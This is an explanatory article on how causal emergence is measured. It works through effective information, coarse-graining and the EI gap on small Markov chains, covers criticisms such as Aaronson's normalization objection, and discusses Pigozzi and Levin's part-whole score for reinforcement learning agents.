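# How causal emergence is measured in reinforcement learning agents

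## What causal emergence claims about an agent

Causal emergence is the idea that a system can have stronger causal structure when described as a whole than when described by its parts, or causal structure that the description by parts lacks. *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) introduced a way to measure this. Researchers have since applied versions of the idea to brains, to models of gene networks and, in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026), to agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a computer program that has learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. The program can be described as a single thing that is braking because the ground is close, or as thousands of numbers inside a neural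 network, each computed from others. The question is whether the first description identifies causes that the second misses, or is only a shorter way of saying the same thing.

The well-known "exclusion argument" in philosophy favours the view that large-scale descriptions are just a shorter way of talking. As Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) summarises it, causal power at two scales at once would be redundant, so all of it must belong to the lowest scale. If the particles in a brain are enough to cause an action, a desire contributes nothing further. *Emergence as the conversion of information* puts the same position in terms of information. Its null hypothesis is that large-scale descriptions are compressions, which help people with limited computing power but never contain more information than their source.

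### Hoel's argument

In *Agent Above, Atom Below*, an essay written for a Foundational Questions Institute contest, Hoel accepts that large scales supervene on small ones, so fixing the state of every particle in a brain also fixes the state of the person. But he denies that the small-scale description must therefore contain all the causal information. He bases his argument on models small enough to calculate with.

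Take a system with four possible states, A to D, that makes one move at each tick of a clock. It is a Markov chain if the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one, whatever happened earlier. A transition matrix lists those probabilities, with one row for each present state:

| Present state | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C | Next: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
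| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system moves at random among A, B and C, but if it starts in D it stays there. A coarse-graining is a rule that groups several detailed states into one. Grouping A, B and C into one state, G, removes the randomness from the description, because G always leads to G and D always leads to D. The four-state table is the micro-level description, and the two-state version is a macro-level description of the same system.

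Certainty alone is cheap, though. Lump all four states together and the result is perfectly predictable, but there is nothing left to predict. A sensible measure of causal strength has to credit a description for how reliably each state leads to the next and also for how many different outcomes it keeps apart. Information theory can do both. The entropy of a variable X measures uncertainty about it:

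H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. Mutual information measures how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone learns X. A friend who truthfully reports a fair coin toss provides 1 bit about it, while a friend who guesses without looking provides none. (Papers that use natural logarithms count in nats instead, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

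In the discussion that followed the essay, Hoel compared a system's causal structure to a communication channel, with the present state as the message that goes in and the next state as the message that comes out. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that a suitable code lets a noisy channel carry more information without any change to the channel. Hoel claims that a macro-level description can work as such a code, correcting errors as well as discarding detail. This is his answer to the null hypothesis that macro-level descriptions only compress.

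He gave Quanta Magazine an example with two groups of ten neurons. Each neuron in the first group connects to several in the second, and when it fires, it usually makes an unpredictable one of them fire. It is therefore very hard to predict exactly which neurons in the second group will fire, even from a full list of those firing in the first. Predicting how many will fire is much easier, since six firing neurons in the first group will very probably lead to six in the second.

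Hoel makes this a claim about causes rather than forecasting by using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a variable and intervening on it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x. To test a causal structure, an experimenter puts the system into each of its states and records what follows. The intervention distribution is the set of probabilities with which she chooses those states. If she only observes the system, its own dynamics determine how often each state occurs, and some states may occur constantly while others never do.

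Some physicists object that noise, which the neuron example depends on, is not real and only represents what a model leaves out. Hoel replies that even a fully deterministic system can show causal emergence if it is degenerate, meaning that several different states lead to the same next state. He concedes that a completely time-reversible system, taken as a whole, cannot show it. This exception matters little for artificial agents, because a neural network that chooses among four engine commands may run without randomness but still sends many different inputs to the same command.

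The argument so far is not specific to agents, and Hoel told Quanta Magazine that the measure might equally pick out rocks, tsunamis and planets. He adds two points about agents in particular. Agents keep their identity while their material is continually replaced, so causal relationships at the scale of the agent can outlast those at the scale of its atoms. Agents also behave as if they had purposes, which Hoel illustrates with an example from William James. Iron filings press against whatever separates them from a magnet, whereas Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet.

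Hoel attributes the difference to the part of the causal structure of Romeo's brain that runs through the world outside it. In isolation, the brain has a set of paths from one state to another. When it is in a body in Verona, its outputs change its surroundings and come back as inputs, which creates new paths that can't be found by inspecting the isolated brain. Hoel compares this to connecting the outputs of a feedforward neural network, in which signals travel only from input to output, back to its inputs, which can greatly change the network's internal causal structure. He calls the extra relationships teleological, but stays neutral on whether the purpose is real or only apparent.

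Hoel thinks that purposive behaviour requires causal emergence, but he allows that causal emergence can occur without purpose. A high measured value of causal emergence therefore does not show that the system is an agent.

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson interprets the theory as a claim that scientific reductionism is false. He told Quanta Magazine that he could hardly find anything in Hoel's essay that an orthodox reductionist would reject, since everyone uses higher levels of abstraction to make useful predictions. Hoel answers that he can prove the gain in information, while others only assert it. They may both be right, because the calculation can be correct without settling whether its result describes the world or a good way of modelling it.

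A 2022 critique, *Causal Emergence*, argues that the macro-level variables in Hoel's account make interventions ambiguous. The four-state chain shows where such ambiguity could come from. An instruction to set the system to G does not specify whether to put it in A, B or C. The choice makes no difference in that chain, because the three rows of the matrix are identical. Where the rows differ, the effect of setting G depends on which of the three states is used.

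### A narrower claim about trained agents

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. In Lunar Lander, one of the six tasks that Pigozzi and Levin use, the state includes the craft's position, speed and tilt. The action is the choice of which engine to fire, if any. The reward is a number that is higher when the craft approaches the pad and lands safely. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. Here the policy is a neural network. Between its input and output are hidden layers, sets of artificial neurons whose activations are intermediate results. For instance, one hidden neuron might become active when the craft is low and falling fast.

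Pigozzi and Levin define causal power as the ability of a composite system to drive subsequent events, and they call causal emergence "one symptom" of it. They take 64 hidden neurons as the parts and the whole layer as the agent's representation, then measure how much the layer predicts about its own future that the parts do not. They interpret the result as a sign of integration or "selfhood", explicitly not of consciousness. Their claim is much more modest than Hoel's, since they do not argue that the agent, rather than its neurons, is the true level of causation. They also say their results cannot establish whether causal emergence drives learning.

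Pigozzi and Levin explain the idea with ants. A group of ants from one colony should have higher causal emergence than a group drawn from several, because colony-mates coordinate through pheromone trails. The analogy is slightly loose, because coordination alone is not enough. If every ant did the same thing, watching them all would predict no more than watching one. Causal emergence depends on information that exists only in the combination of the parts, which researchers call synergy. Pigozzi and Levin illustrate it with depth perception, which needs both eyes open at once.

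### Two definitions under one name

Hoel uses the term "causal emergence" for a different quantity than Pigozzi and Levin do. Hoel's quantity, the older of the two, is the EI gap. Effective information (EI) is a measure of causal strength based on interventions, and the gap is the EI of a macro-level description minus the EI of the micro-level description. A positive gap means that the coarser description has the stronger causal structure. In the example systems of *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, EI can peak at the macro level even though the micro-level mechanisms completely specify the macro-level ones. The EI gap is used to find the level of description at which the present most effectively determines the future. Calculating it requires the system's transition probabilities and a coarse-graining to compare with the micro level.

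The other quantity is the part-whole score, from *Reconciling emergences* by Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020). It measures the information about the future that the parts provide jointly but no part provides alone. It needs no coarse-graining and can be estimated from recordings of a system, without intervening on it. Rosas and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because they think the older framework rests on assumptions that real cases rarely satisfy. They also state that, with observational data, "causal" refers to the ability to predict, as in the work of the economist Clive Granger. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a part, so the same system can have emergence under one choice of variables but not another.

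The two measures can disagree about the same system. One example is a pair of switches, a small version of a system that Rosas and colleagues use. At each step, the first switch is on if exactly one of the two was on before, and a coin toss sets the second. If the starting positions are random, neither switch's position alone helps predict what comes next, but the two positions together determine the first switch's next position. The part-whole score is therefore positive. Yet every way of grouping the four joint positions lowers effective information, so there is no causal emergence as measured by the EI gap. In the chain with states A to D, grouping A, B and C raises effective information, but the chain has no part-whole score until someone decides what its parts are, because the table lists only states.

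The main reinforcement learning study, by Pigozzi and Levin, computes a part-whole score from the recorded activity of running policies. It cites the 2013 paper by Hoel and colleagues for the general notion of a whole that exceeds the sum of its parts, but it does not compute an EI gap. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against Hoel's argument about scale, and inferring causal power from them requires separate evidence. A lander's height changes gradually, for example, so hidden activity that reflects its current height will help to predict hidden activity a moment later. As with the barometer, this would be true even if directly altering the activity had little effect on what followed.

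## Computing effective information from a transition matrix

The EI gap compares two values of effective information, so the first task is to compute one of them. This takes nothing more than a transition matrix. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, describes the procedure for a Markov chain with finitely many states:

1. List the n states that the system can be in.
2. Set the system to each of them with the same probability, 1/n.
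3. For each state, read off the probabilities of the next state. These are one row of the matrix.
4. Average the rows. This gives the distribution of next states over all the interventions together.
5. Measure how far each row departs from the average, and take the mean.

If a row equals the average, setting the system to that state makes no more difference to what follows than setting it at random. If a row is far from the average, the state has distinctive consequences. The usual measure of how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

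D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(e) log₂ [P(e) / Q(e)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes e, and an outcome with P(e) = 0 adds nothing. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping P and Q usually changes the answer. For effective information, P is always a row and Q is always the average. If C is the state that the experimenter sets and E is the state that follows, then:

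EI = (1/n) Σ D( P(E | do(c)) ‖ P(E) )

This sum runs over the n states c. Hoel calls each state's divergence its "effect information", so EI is the average effect information of the system's states.

### Three chains by hand

Hoel tries the formula on three Markov chains with four states each, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The most instructive is a mixed chain, in which two states lead to random outcomes and two lead to a certain one:

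| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the rows | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

In the rows for 00 and 01, each possible outcome has a probability of 1/3, which is twice its average of 1/6. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so both rows have a divergence of 1 bit. In the other two rows, the only possible outcome has a probability of 1, which is also twice its average, so the divergence is 1 bit there too. The mean of the four divergences is 1 bit.

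A guessing game gives the same answer. One person sets the chain to a state chosen at random, and a colleague who sees only the next state tries to infer the original one. If she sees 11, the original state was 10 or 11. If she sees anything else, it was 00 or 01. Either way, she has halved the number of candidates, from four to two, and so gained 1 bit of information. This matches Hoel's account of EI as a communication channel, in which EI equals the uncertainty about the intervention beforehand, log₂ n, minus the uncertainty that remains once the effect is known.

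Another of Hoel's three chains is a permutation, so each state always leads to the same next state, and no two states lead to the same one. The chain goes from 00 to 10 to 11 to 01 and back to 00. The average row has 1/4 in every column, so each actual outcome is four times as likely as it is in the average row. EI is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the colleague can always name the choice. In the remaining chain, every entry is 1/4, so every row equals the average. The colleague learns nothing, and EI is 0 bits.

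Effective information can't exceed log₂ n bits for n states, so four states yield at most 2 bits. Each row makes up 1/n of the average row, so no outcome can be more than n times as likely in a row as it is on average, and no row's divergence from the average can exceed log₂ n. Effective information reaches this limit only when no two states share a possible outcome. With n states and n possible outcomes, each state must then lead to exactly one outcome of its own, so the transition matrix is a permutation.

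### Noise and convergence

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference of two logarithms. Splitting the formula for EI in this way and averaging over the rows gives:

EI = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the entropy of the average row, and H(E | C) is the average entropy of the separate rows. Their difference, the effective information, is the mutual information between the present and next state when an experimenter has made every present state equally likely. In the mixed chain, the average row has three outcomes at 1/6 and one at 1/2, so H(E) = 3 × (1/6) log₂ 6 + (1/2) log₂ 2, or about 1.79 bits. Two of the rows have an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the other two have zero entropy, so H(E | C) is about 0.79 bits. The difference is 1 bit, as before.

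This form shows that a system can lose effective information in two ways. Noise makes the outcome of each state uncertain, which raises H(E | C). Convergence, in which several states lead to the same outcome, makes some next states much more common than others and so lowers H(E). Hoel has a coefficient for each, and Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, writes them as follows:

determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n

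degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Both run from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is determinism minus degeneracy. The two 1s cancel, leaving [H(E) − H(E | C)] / log₂ n, and the numerator is EI. Therefore:

EI = effectiveness × log₂ n

The 2016 paper defines determinism and degeneracy using divergences from a uniform distribution, but the values are the same, because the divergence of any distribution from the uniform one is log₂ n minus its entropy. *Emergence as the conversion of information* leaves out the division by log₂ n, so its determinism and degeneracy are in bits and EI is the difference between them. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) includes the division but uses H(E | C) for the entropy of the average row, which most authors call H(E).

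The earlier chain with states A to D shows noise and convergence separately. When A, B and C each lead to A, B or C with equal probability and D stays where it is, EI is 0.81 bits. If A, B and C instead all lead to A with certainty, the randomness is gone but EI is still 0.81 bits. In both versions, the colleague in the guessing game can work out from the next state whether the system started in D, but if it didn't, she can't tell which of A, B and C it started in.

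| Chain | H(E) | H(E \| C) | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mixed | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Uniform | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to D, noisy | 2 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| A to D, converging | 0.81 | 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Degeneracy is zero in the noisy chain, even though A, B and C have identical rows, because the coefficient depends only on how uneven the average row is, and that chain's average row is perfectly even. Hoel describes degeneracy as convergence that is not due to noise. When noisy rows overlap, the loss appears as low determinism instead. A degeneracy of zero therefore doesn't mean that each state has its own effects. The uniform chain also has a degeneracy of zero, and its states all have the same effects.

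Hoel connects the coefficients to two older ideas about causes, sufficiency and necessity. A state is sufficient for the next one if it always leads there, and necessary if no other state does. Noise makes states less sufficient, and they become less necessary when several lead to the same next state. If effectiveness is 1, every state is both sufficient and necessary for the state that follows it.

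### What size adds

Effectiveness doesn't measure how many alternatives a system controls. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 positions, each giving its bulb a different brightness. Both work perfectly, so both have an effectiveness of 1, and no test of sufficiency or necessity would distinguish them. But the switch has an EI of log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while the dial has log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Hoel thinks this difference is right, since the dial gives its user much finer control over what happens.

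Because of the factor log₂ n, a large mechanism with low effectiveness can also have a higher EI than a small one with high effectiveness. Suppose a fault left the dial's bulb with only four levels of brightness, each produced by 64 positions. Effectiveness would fall to 0.25, but EI would be 2 bits, still twice that of the working switch. An EI value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of states. When two descriptions differ greatly in size, the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* recommends dividing EI by log₂ n, which gives effectiveness.

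### Why an experimenter sets the states

Hoel argues against computing the mutual information from how often each state follows each other state as the system runs. This would often be easier, but he objects that the result would depend on what the system happened to be doing. His example is a ring of units that copy one another.

In a ring of three on/off units, each unit takes the value its left-hand neighbour had at the previous step. Each of the eight joint states leads with certainty to one next state, and no two lead to the same state, so EI is 3 bits. The observed mutual information between successive states depends on how varied the starting state is, even though the mechanism stays the same. If the ring always starts with every unit off, it never changes, and the observed mutual information is zero. If it starts with one unit on, the "on" travels around the ring, the record contains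 three states in equal proportion, and the observed mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Observation gives the full 3 bits only if the starting state varies over all eight possibilities.

Comolatti and Hoel note that any system that settles into a single state would appear to have no causation if judged by its observed long-run frequencies. For example, the state of a lander at rest on its pad doesn't vary in the recording, but firing an engine would still lift the craft.

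Hoel makes this argument against measures of emergence that use observed mutual information, including the family that contains the part-whole score. It is a strong argument against interpreting such a score as the strength of a mechanism. It is weaker against Rosas and colleagues, who say that by "causal" they mean predictive when the data are observational.

Interventions also rule out common causes as explanations, such as the falling air pressure behind both the barometer reading and the storm. Setting a variable at random cuts its link to whatever normally drives it, so any dependence that remains must come from that variable. Hoel compares this to a randomised trial, in which a coin toss, rather than the patients' prior health, decides who gets the drug.

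The calculation is interventional only if the matrix's rows are correct as well as equally weighted. Comolatti and Hoel interpret each entry as the probability of a next state after someone sets the present one. A matrix estimated from recordings has that meaning only if the recorded state includes everything relevant to the next one. Otherwise a hidden common cause can distort the rows, and weighting them equally won't correct this. Recordings also provide no transition probabilities for states that never occurred. Both problems are easier to avoid in a simulator, where the experimenter can set any state and run the simulation forward.

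Critics dispute whether every state deserves equal weight, including states that the system would never reach by itself. The matrix also grows very quickly with the size of the system. Even if each of the 64 hidden neurons in Pigozzi and Levin's networks could only be on or off, a layer would have 2⁶⁴ states, and the matrix would need about 18 quintillion rows. Real activations vary continuously, so in practice researchers have to estimate EI by other means. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a comparison of several related measures, gives practicality as the reason for using a system's spontaneous activity instead of weighting all states equally. Measures based on spontaneous activity apply to a much wider range of systems, and researchers can estimate them from real data if the system's statistics stay stable over time.

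### From two parts to a whole system

EI began as a way to measure the influence of one part of a system on another. Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, used it for networks such as the brain, and Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, made it a component of his theory that consciousness is the capacity to integrate information. EI is calculated by dividing a system into parts A and B, replacing A's outputs with independent random noise, and measuring how much information B's responses carry about that noise. Tononi then repeats this in the other direction and adds the two results. Integrated information, written Φ, is that sum for the division across which the two parts affect each other least, relative to their capacity.

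One of Tononi's examples is a digital camera sensor with a million light-sensitive diodes. The sensor can be in an immense number of states, but disturbing some diodes does nothing to the others. The effective information between any two groups of diodes is zero, and so is Φ.

Hoel and colleagues applied the same calculation to the effect of the whole system's present state on its next state, rather than the effect of one part on another. EI in this form doesn't depend on whether Tononi is right about consciousness, but it also no longer measures integration. For example, three independent switches that each stay in position have eight joint states, each of which leads to itself. This is a permutation, so EI is 3 bits, the same as for the ring of copying units. Tononi's version distinguishes the two systems, because it is zero between one switch and the other two but 1 bit in each direction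 between one unit of the ring and the other two. A high EI in Hoel's version therefore wouldn't show that an agent's parts work together, which is what Pigozzi and Levin want a score to indicate.

Comolatti and Hoel point out that other researchers later arrived at the same quantity without citing the earlier work, and named it "causal specificity". This is some reason to think that EI captures something people want from a measure of causation, but it doesn't rule out equally good measures. *Emergence as the conversion of information* acknowledges that nobody has shown EI to be the only correct one.

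EI covers one step, from the present state to the next, and its value depends on the step's length. In Hoel's mixed chain, EI is 1 bit over one step but only about 0.46 bits over two, because the chain eventually moves from the states with random outcomes to 11 and stays there. The permutation chain keeps its 2 bits over any number of steps. In a system without memory, lengthening the step never raises EI. Anyone who reports EI for a simulated lander therefore needs to say how much simulated time a step covers.

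## Finding the macro-level and taking the gap

The EI gap needs a second value of effective information, for a macro-level description of the same system. For a Markov chain, that description is a smaller transition matrix, which an analyst computes from the original. Hoel treats setting a group of states as an average over setting each of its members, which leads to this procedure:

1. Choose a partition, which divides the n states into m groups so that every state belongs to exactly one of them.
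2. In each row of the matrix, add up the probabilities of all the next states that belong to the same group.
3. Average the rows of the states that belong to the same group. This leaves a matrix with m rows and m columns.
4. Check that the new matrix reproduces the behaviour of the original system.
5. Compute EI for the new matrix, setting each group with probability 1/m.
6. Subtract the EI of the original matrix.
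7. Repeat with other partitions and keep the one with the highest EI.

For two groups A and B, steps 2 and 3 amount to:

P(B | do(A)) = (1/|A|) Σ Σ P(b | do(a))

The sums run over the states a in A and b in B, and |A| is the number of states in A. We add the columns because landing anywhere in B counts as reaching B, and we average the rows because an experimenter who sets A picks one of its states at random. Step 5 gives every group the same weight, however many states it contains. Most of the dispute about causal emergence concerns this step.

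### An eight-state chain

Hoel's standard example is a larger version of the chain with states A to D. Each of states 1 to 7 leads to any of states 1 to 7 with probability 1/7, and state 8 always leads to itself. These states could describe a craft that drifts at random among seven positions in the air and never lands, or stays on the ground if it starts there.

Every column of this matrix has an average of 1/8, so H(E) is 3 bits. Seven of the eight rows have an entropy of log₂ 7 and the last has none. Therefore:

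EI = 3 − (7/8) log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits

The micro-level EI is about 0.54 bits (Hoel prints 0.55). If we group states 1 to 7 as G, then G always leads to G and state 8 always leads to state 8, so the macro-level EI is 1 bit and the gap is about 0.46 bits.

The macro-level has higher EI despite having far fewer states. EI is effectiveness times log₂ n, and grouping cuts log₂ n from 3 to 1. But effectiveness rises more than fivefold, from 0.18 to 1, which outweighs the threefold cut. The gap widens with more random states. If 999 states lead to one another at random and one stays put, the micro-level EI is only 0.01 bits, while the two-group description still has 1 bit. The gap can never exceed log₂ m, the maximum EI of a macro-level with m states.

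States can be grouped even if their rows differ. In another of Hoel's examples, states 1 to 7 all have different rows, and the micro-level EI is 0.81 bits. But none of these states leads to state 8, so the macro-level matrix is the same as before and its EI is still 1 bit.

Trying every partition to find the best one is feasible only for tiny systems. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) gives 15 partitions for four states and 4,140 for eight. Twenty states have about 52 trillion. The search also returns a best partition even when there is no emergence. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the best available coarse-graining can still score lower than the original description, so the comparison in step 6 remains necessary.

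### Checking the macro-level matrix

Averaging always produces a macro-level matrix, even when that matrix describes the system badly. The permutation chain from the previous section, which cycles through 00, 10, 11 and 01, is an example. Suppose 00 and 10 are grouped as X, and 11 and 01 as Y. One member of X leads to X and the other to Y, and the same is true of the members of Y, so every entry in the macro-level matrix is 1/2. That matrix describes a series of fair coin tosses, but the real system repeats X, X, Y, Y, so it is always in Y two steps after being in X.

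A macro-level matrix is exact if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Mathematicians call a partition with this property lumpable. Liu and Zhang express the condition as a requirement that running the system and then grouping the result gives the same answer as grouping first and then running the macro-level chain. If X instead contains 00 and 11, and Y contains 10 and 01, the partition is lumpable because the system alternates between X and Y. It still isn't emergent, because the macro-level chain has an EI of 1 bit and the original chain has 2 bits.

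A partition can also fail the check but have a positive gap. Suppose state 1 in the eight-state chain moved to state 8 with probability 0.7. Averaging over states 1 to 7 gives G a 0.1 probability of reaching state 8, but the true probability is 0.7 for state 1 and zero for the other six. The gap is still about 0.12 bits, because EI is about 0.76 bits for the macro-level matrix and 0.64 bits for the original. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised this ambiguity about setting G in *Causal Emergence*.

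Hoel's original theory selects the partition with the highest EI and, as Liu and Zhang note, does not penalize such errors. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) checks each partition by starting a simulated walker in every state and comparing the two levels over the next five steps, and discards the partition if they differ at all. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check because they found that it made no significant difference to their results, though they did not publish the comparison. Keeping the check seems safer for a trained agent, since few groupings of the agent's states are likely to be exact.

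### Emergence without noise

The eight-state chain is random, but Hoel also describes a deterministic network from the 2013 paper. Its six on/off units are AND gates, so each turns on only if both its inputs were on at the previous step. The network has 64 joint states, and its EI is 2.43 bits. Determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.59, so effectiveness is 0.41. A search over groupings finds a macro-level description with an EI of 3 bits and an effectiveness of 1.

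These numbers come from a ring of three pairs of gates, in which both gates of each pair take their inputs from the two gates of the previous pair. When an experimenter sets all 64 states equally often, both gates of a pair are on in a quarter of the trials. The next pair therefore turns on with probability 1/4 and is otherwise off, which gives it an entropy of 0.81 bits. The three pairs together have 2.43 bits, and there is no noise to subtract.

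At the macro level, each pair becomes one unit, which is on if both gates are on and off otherwise. Each unit copies the one before it, so the network is now the ring of three copying units from the previous section, which has an EI of 3 bits. The 0.57-bit gap comes entirely from removing degeneracy. Such cases may be unusual, because Comolatti and Hoel found that in deterministic systems causation is mostly weaker at the macro level than at the micro level.

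### The objection to the weights

In both examples, the weights change between levels. An experimenter who sets the eight states equally often chooses state 8 in one trial out of eight, but if she sets the two groups equally often, she chooses it in one trial out of two. In the ring of gates, a pair is on in a quarter of the micro-level trials and half of the macro-level ones.

Aaronson thinks this explains the whole effect, which he calls "a normalization issue". He uses a variant of the eight-state chain in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and its EI values are the same. In his view, a fair comparison requires each group's macro-level weight to be the sum of its members' micro-level weights. Hoel sent him a five-page response, and Aaronson kept his position.

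The experimenter could just as well use the macro-level weights on the original matrix, setting state 8 with a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven states with a probability of 1/14. The entropy of the next state is then 2.40 bits, of which 1.40 bits is noise, leaving exactly 1 bit. She could also use the original weights at the macro level, setting G with a probability of 7/8 and state 8 with a probability of 1/8, which gives 0.54 bits.

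| Probability of setting state 8 | Information at the micro level | Information at the macro level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two levels have equal EI whenever they share weights. The EI gap of 0.46 bits is the difference between 1 bit at the macro level, where each state has a weight of 1/2, and 0.54 bits at the micro level, where each state has a weight of 1/8.

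A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this point general. It says that processing a signal can't add information about where the signal came from. Grouping is a form of processing, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the group. For the same set of trials, then, the present group can't provide more information about the next group than the present state provides about the next state. So any EI gap is the difference of two quantities:

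EI gap = information gained by reweighting the micro-level matrix − information lost by grouping

The loss is never negative, so a positive gap can only come from the reweighting. The gain is 0.46 bits in the eight-state chain and 0.57 bits in the ring of AND gates, and the loss is zero in both.

### Hoel's replies

Hoel acknowledges that macro-level models change the weights, or "warp" the intervention distribution, and justifies this by analogy with Shannon's channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry under any choice of input probabilities. Uniform inputs often carry less information than the capacity allows. The eight-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit, but a uniform distribution over its states uses only 0.54 bits, while a uniform distribution over the two groups uses the full bit.

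He illustrates the analogy by sending a twelve-bit message through the chain with states A to D. If each state stands for a different pair of bits, the message takes six steps but will probably arrive with many errors, because the chain scrambles A, B and C together. If D stands for one bit value and A, B and C all stand for the other, the message takes twelve steps and arrives without errors.

Besides grouping states, an analyst can change the weights by leaving some states out of the model. In another of Hoel's chains, six states lead to a random next state and two lead to themselves. EI is 0.63 bits over all eight states and 1 bit without the six random ones. Hoel also allows the analyst to hold some variables at a fixed value, or to let them vary unseen in the background. In a simulated system with eight elements, the best EI moved closer to the channel capacity as he allowed more of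 these choices.

The analogy also shows that some systems can't have an EI gap. If the rows of a matrix are rearrangements of one another and its columns have equal sums, as in every permutation matrix, uniform weights already reach the channel capacity, so no coarse-graining can increase EI.

However, the channel capacity is a property of the micro-level matrix, so the original eight-state chain also gives the full 1 bit with the right weights. The analogy gives good support to the claim that a macro-level description can help people choose informative interventions, but much less to Hoel's stronger claim that the macro level has causal influence "above and beyond" the micro level.

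Hoel has two further arguments for using uniform weights at each level. The first is that nature may drive some systems with inputs that are uniform at a macro level. Aaronson answers that unknown influences could produce many other distributions too. The second is that an experimenter testing a light switch tries "up" and "down" equally often, and Hoel thinks it would be nonsensical to weight the two positions by the atoms involved. Jansma and Hoel compare this to running a randomised trial at every scale. They add that weights carried up from the micro level would amount to an observational distribution, which is a poor basis for judging causes.

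The light-switch example convincingly shows how people test switches, but it only justifies a choice of weights for questions about the switch. An experimenter could use the same weights on the atoms by tossing a coin to choose "up" or "down" and then picking an arrangement of atoms that fits. The point about observation is weaker, because a person who sets the eight states at random has also intervened on the group, only with unequal probabilities.

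### Other measures of causation

The problem may lie with EI, and other measures may show causal emergence without that problem. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, noted that all the evidence so far had come from EI and integrated information, two related measures with similar assumptions. In the 2025 version of the survey, they tested more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology and statistics. Their main test system has 16 states in two groups of eight, and always jumps from one group to the other. They used three intervention distributions: uniform weights, the system's own long-run frequencies, and equal weights on the states most similar to the actual one. Every measure showed causal emergence for at least some transitions.

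A measure based on the work of the philosopher Ellery Eells shows how this happens. It is the probability of an effect after a given cause, minus its probability after the other possible causes. When the test system is as noisy as possible, each state leads to each of the eight states in the other group with probability 1/8. With uniform weights, setting one particular state raises the probability of one of those next states by only about 0.07. Setting the group raises the probability that the other group comes next from 0 to 1.

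The two groups are the same size, so uniform weights on the states are also uniform on the groups. Aaronson's objection about changing weights therefore doesn't apply, and the survey shows that causal emergence isn't confined to mismatched weights. But grouping the states changes the effect as well as the cause. It is much easier to guarantee that a system will land somewhere in a group of eight than in one exact state. EI accounts for this because it depends on how many outcomes a description distinguishes, and it is 1 bit at both levels.

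Comolatti and Hoel found EI to be the most conservative of their measures. They also concede that EI showed no emergence on average when weighted by observed frequencies, which makes it equal to mutual information. They reply that mutual information is not generally considered a measure of causation. That objection is fair for observed data, but the data-processing inequality applies equally to weights that an experimenter imposes, provided both levels share them. They also have doubts about two other measures. One, based on David Lewis's account of causes, averaged out to zero, and the other, based on flipping single bits, showed emergence under every condition they tried.

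### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel stops using EI to detect emergence and scores each level by its effectiveness instead. This removes the factor log₂ n, which favoured descriptions with many states.

Hoel also replaces the search for a single best level with a path of increasingly coarse partitions. Each partition merges some groups of the one before, and the analyst records the change in effectiveness at every step. The path ends at the partition with the highest effectiveness or, if several tie, at the one with the most groups. The total gain in effectiveness along the path is the system's degree of causal emergence. In one of Hoel's examples, four of the eight states have identical rows. Effectiveness rises from 0.66 to 1 as those four merge, and merging more states doesn't increase it further.

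Another measure, which Hoel calls emergent complexity, describes how the gains are spread along the path. It is the entropy of the steps' shares of the total gain, so it is zero if one step supplies the whole gain. Hoel compares two similar systems and finds 2.07 bits for the one with structure at intermediate scales and 1.67 bits for the one without.

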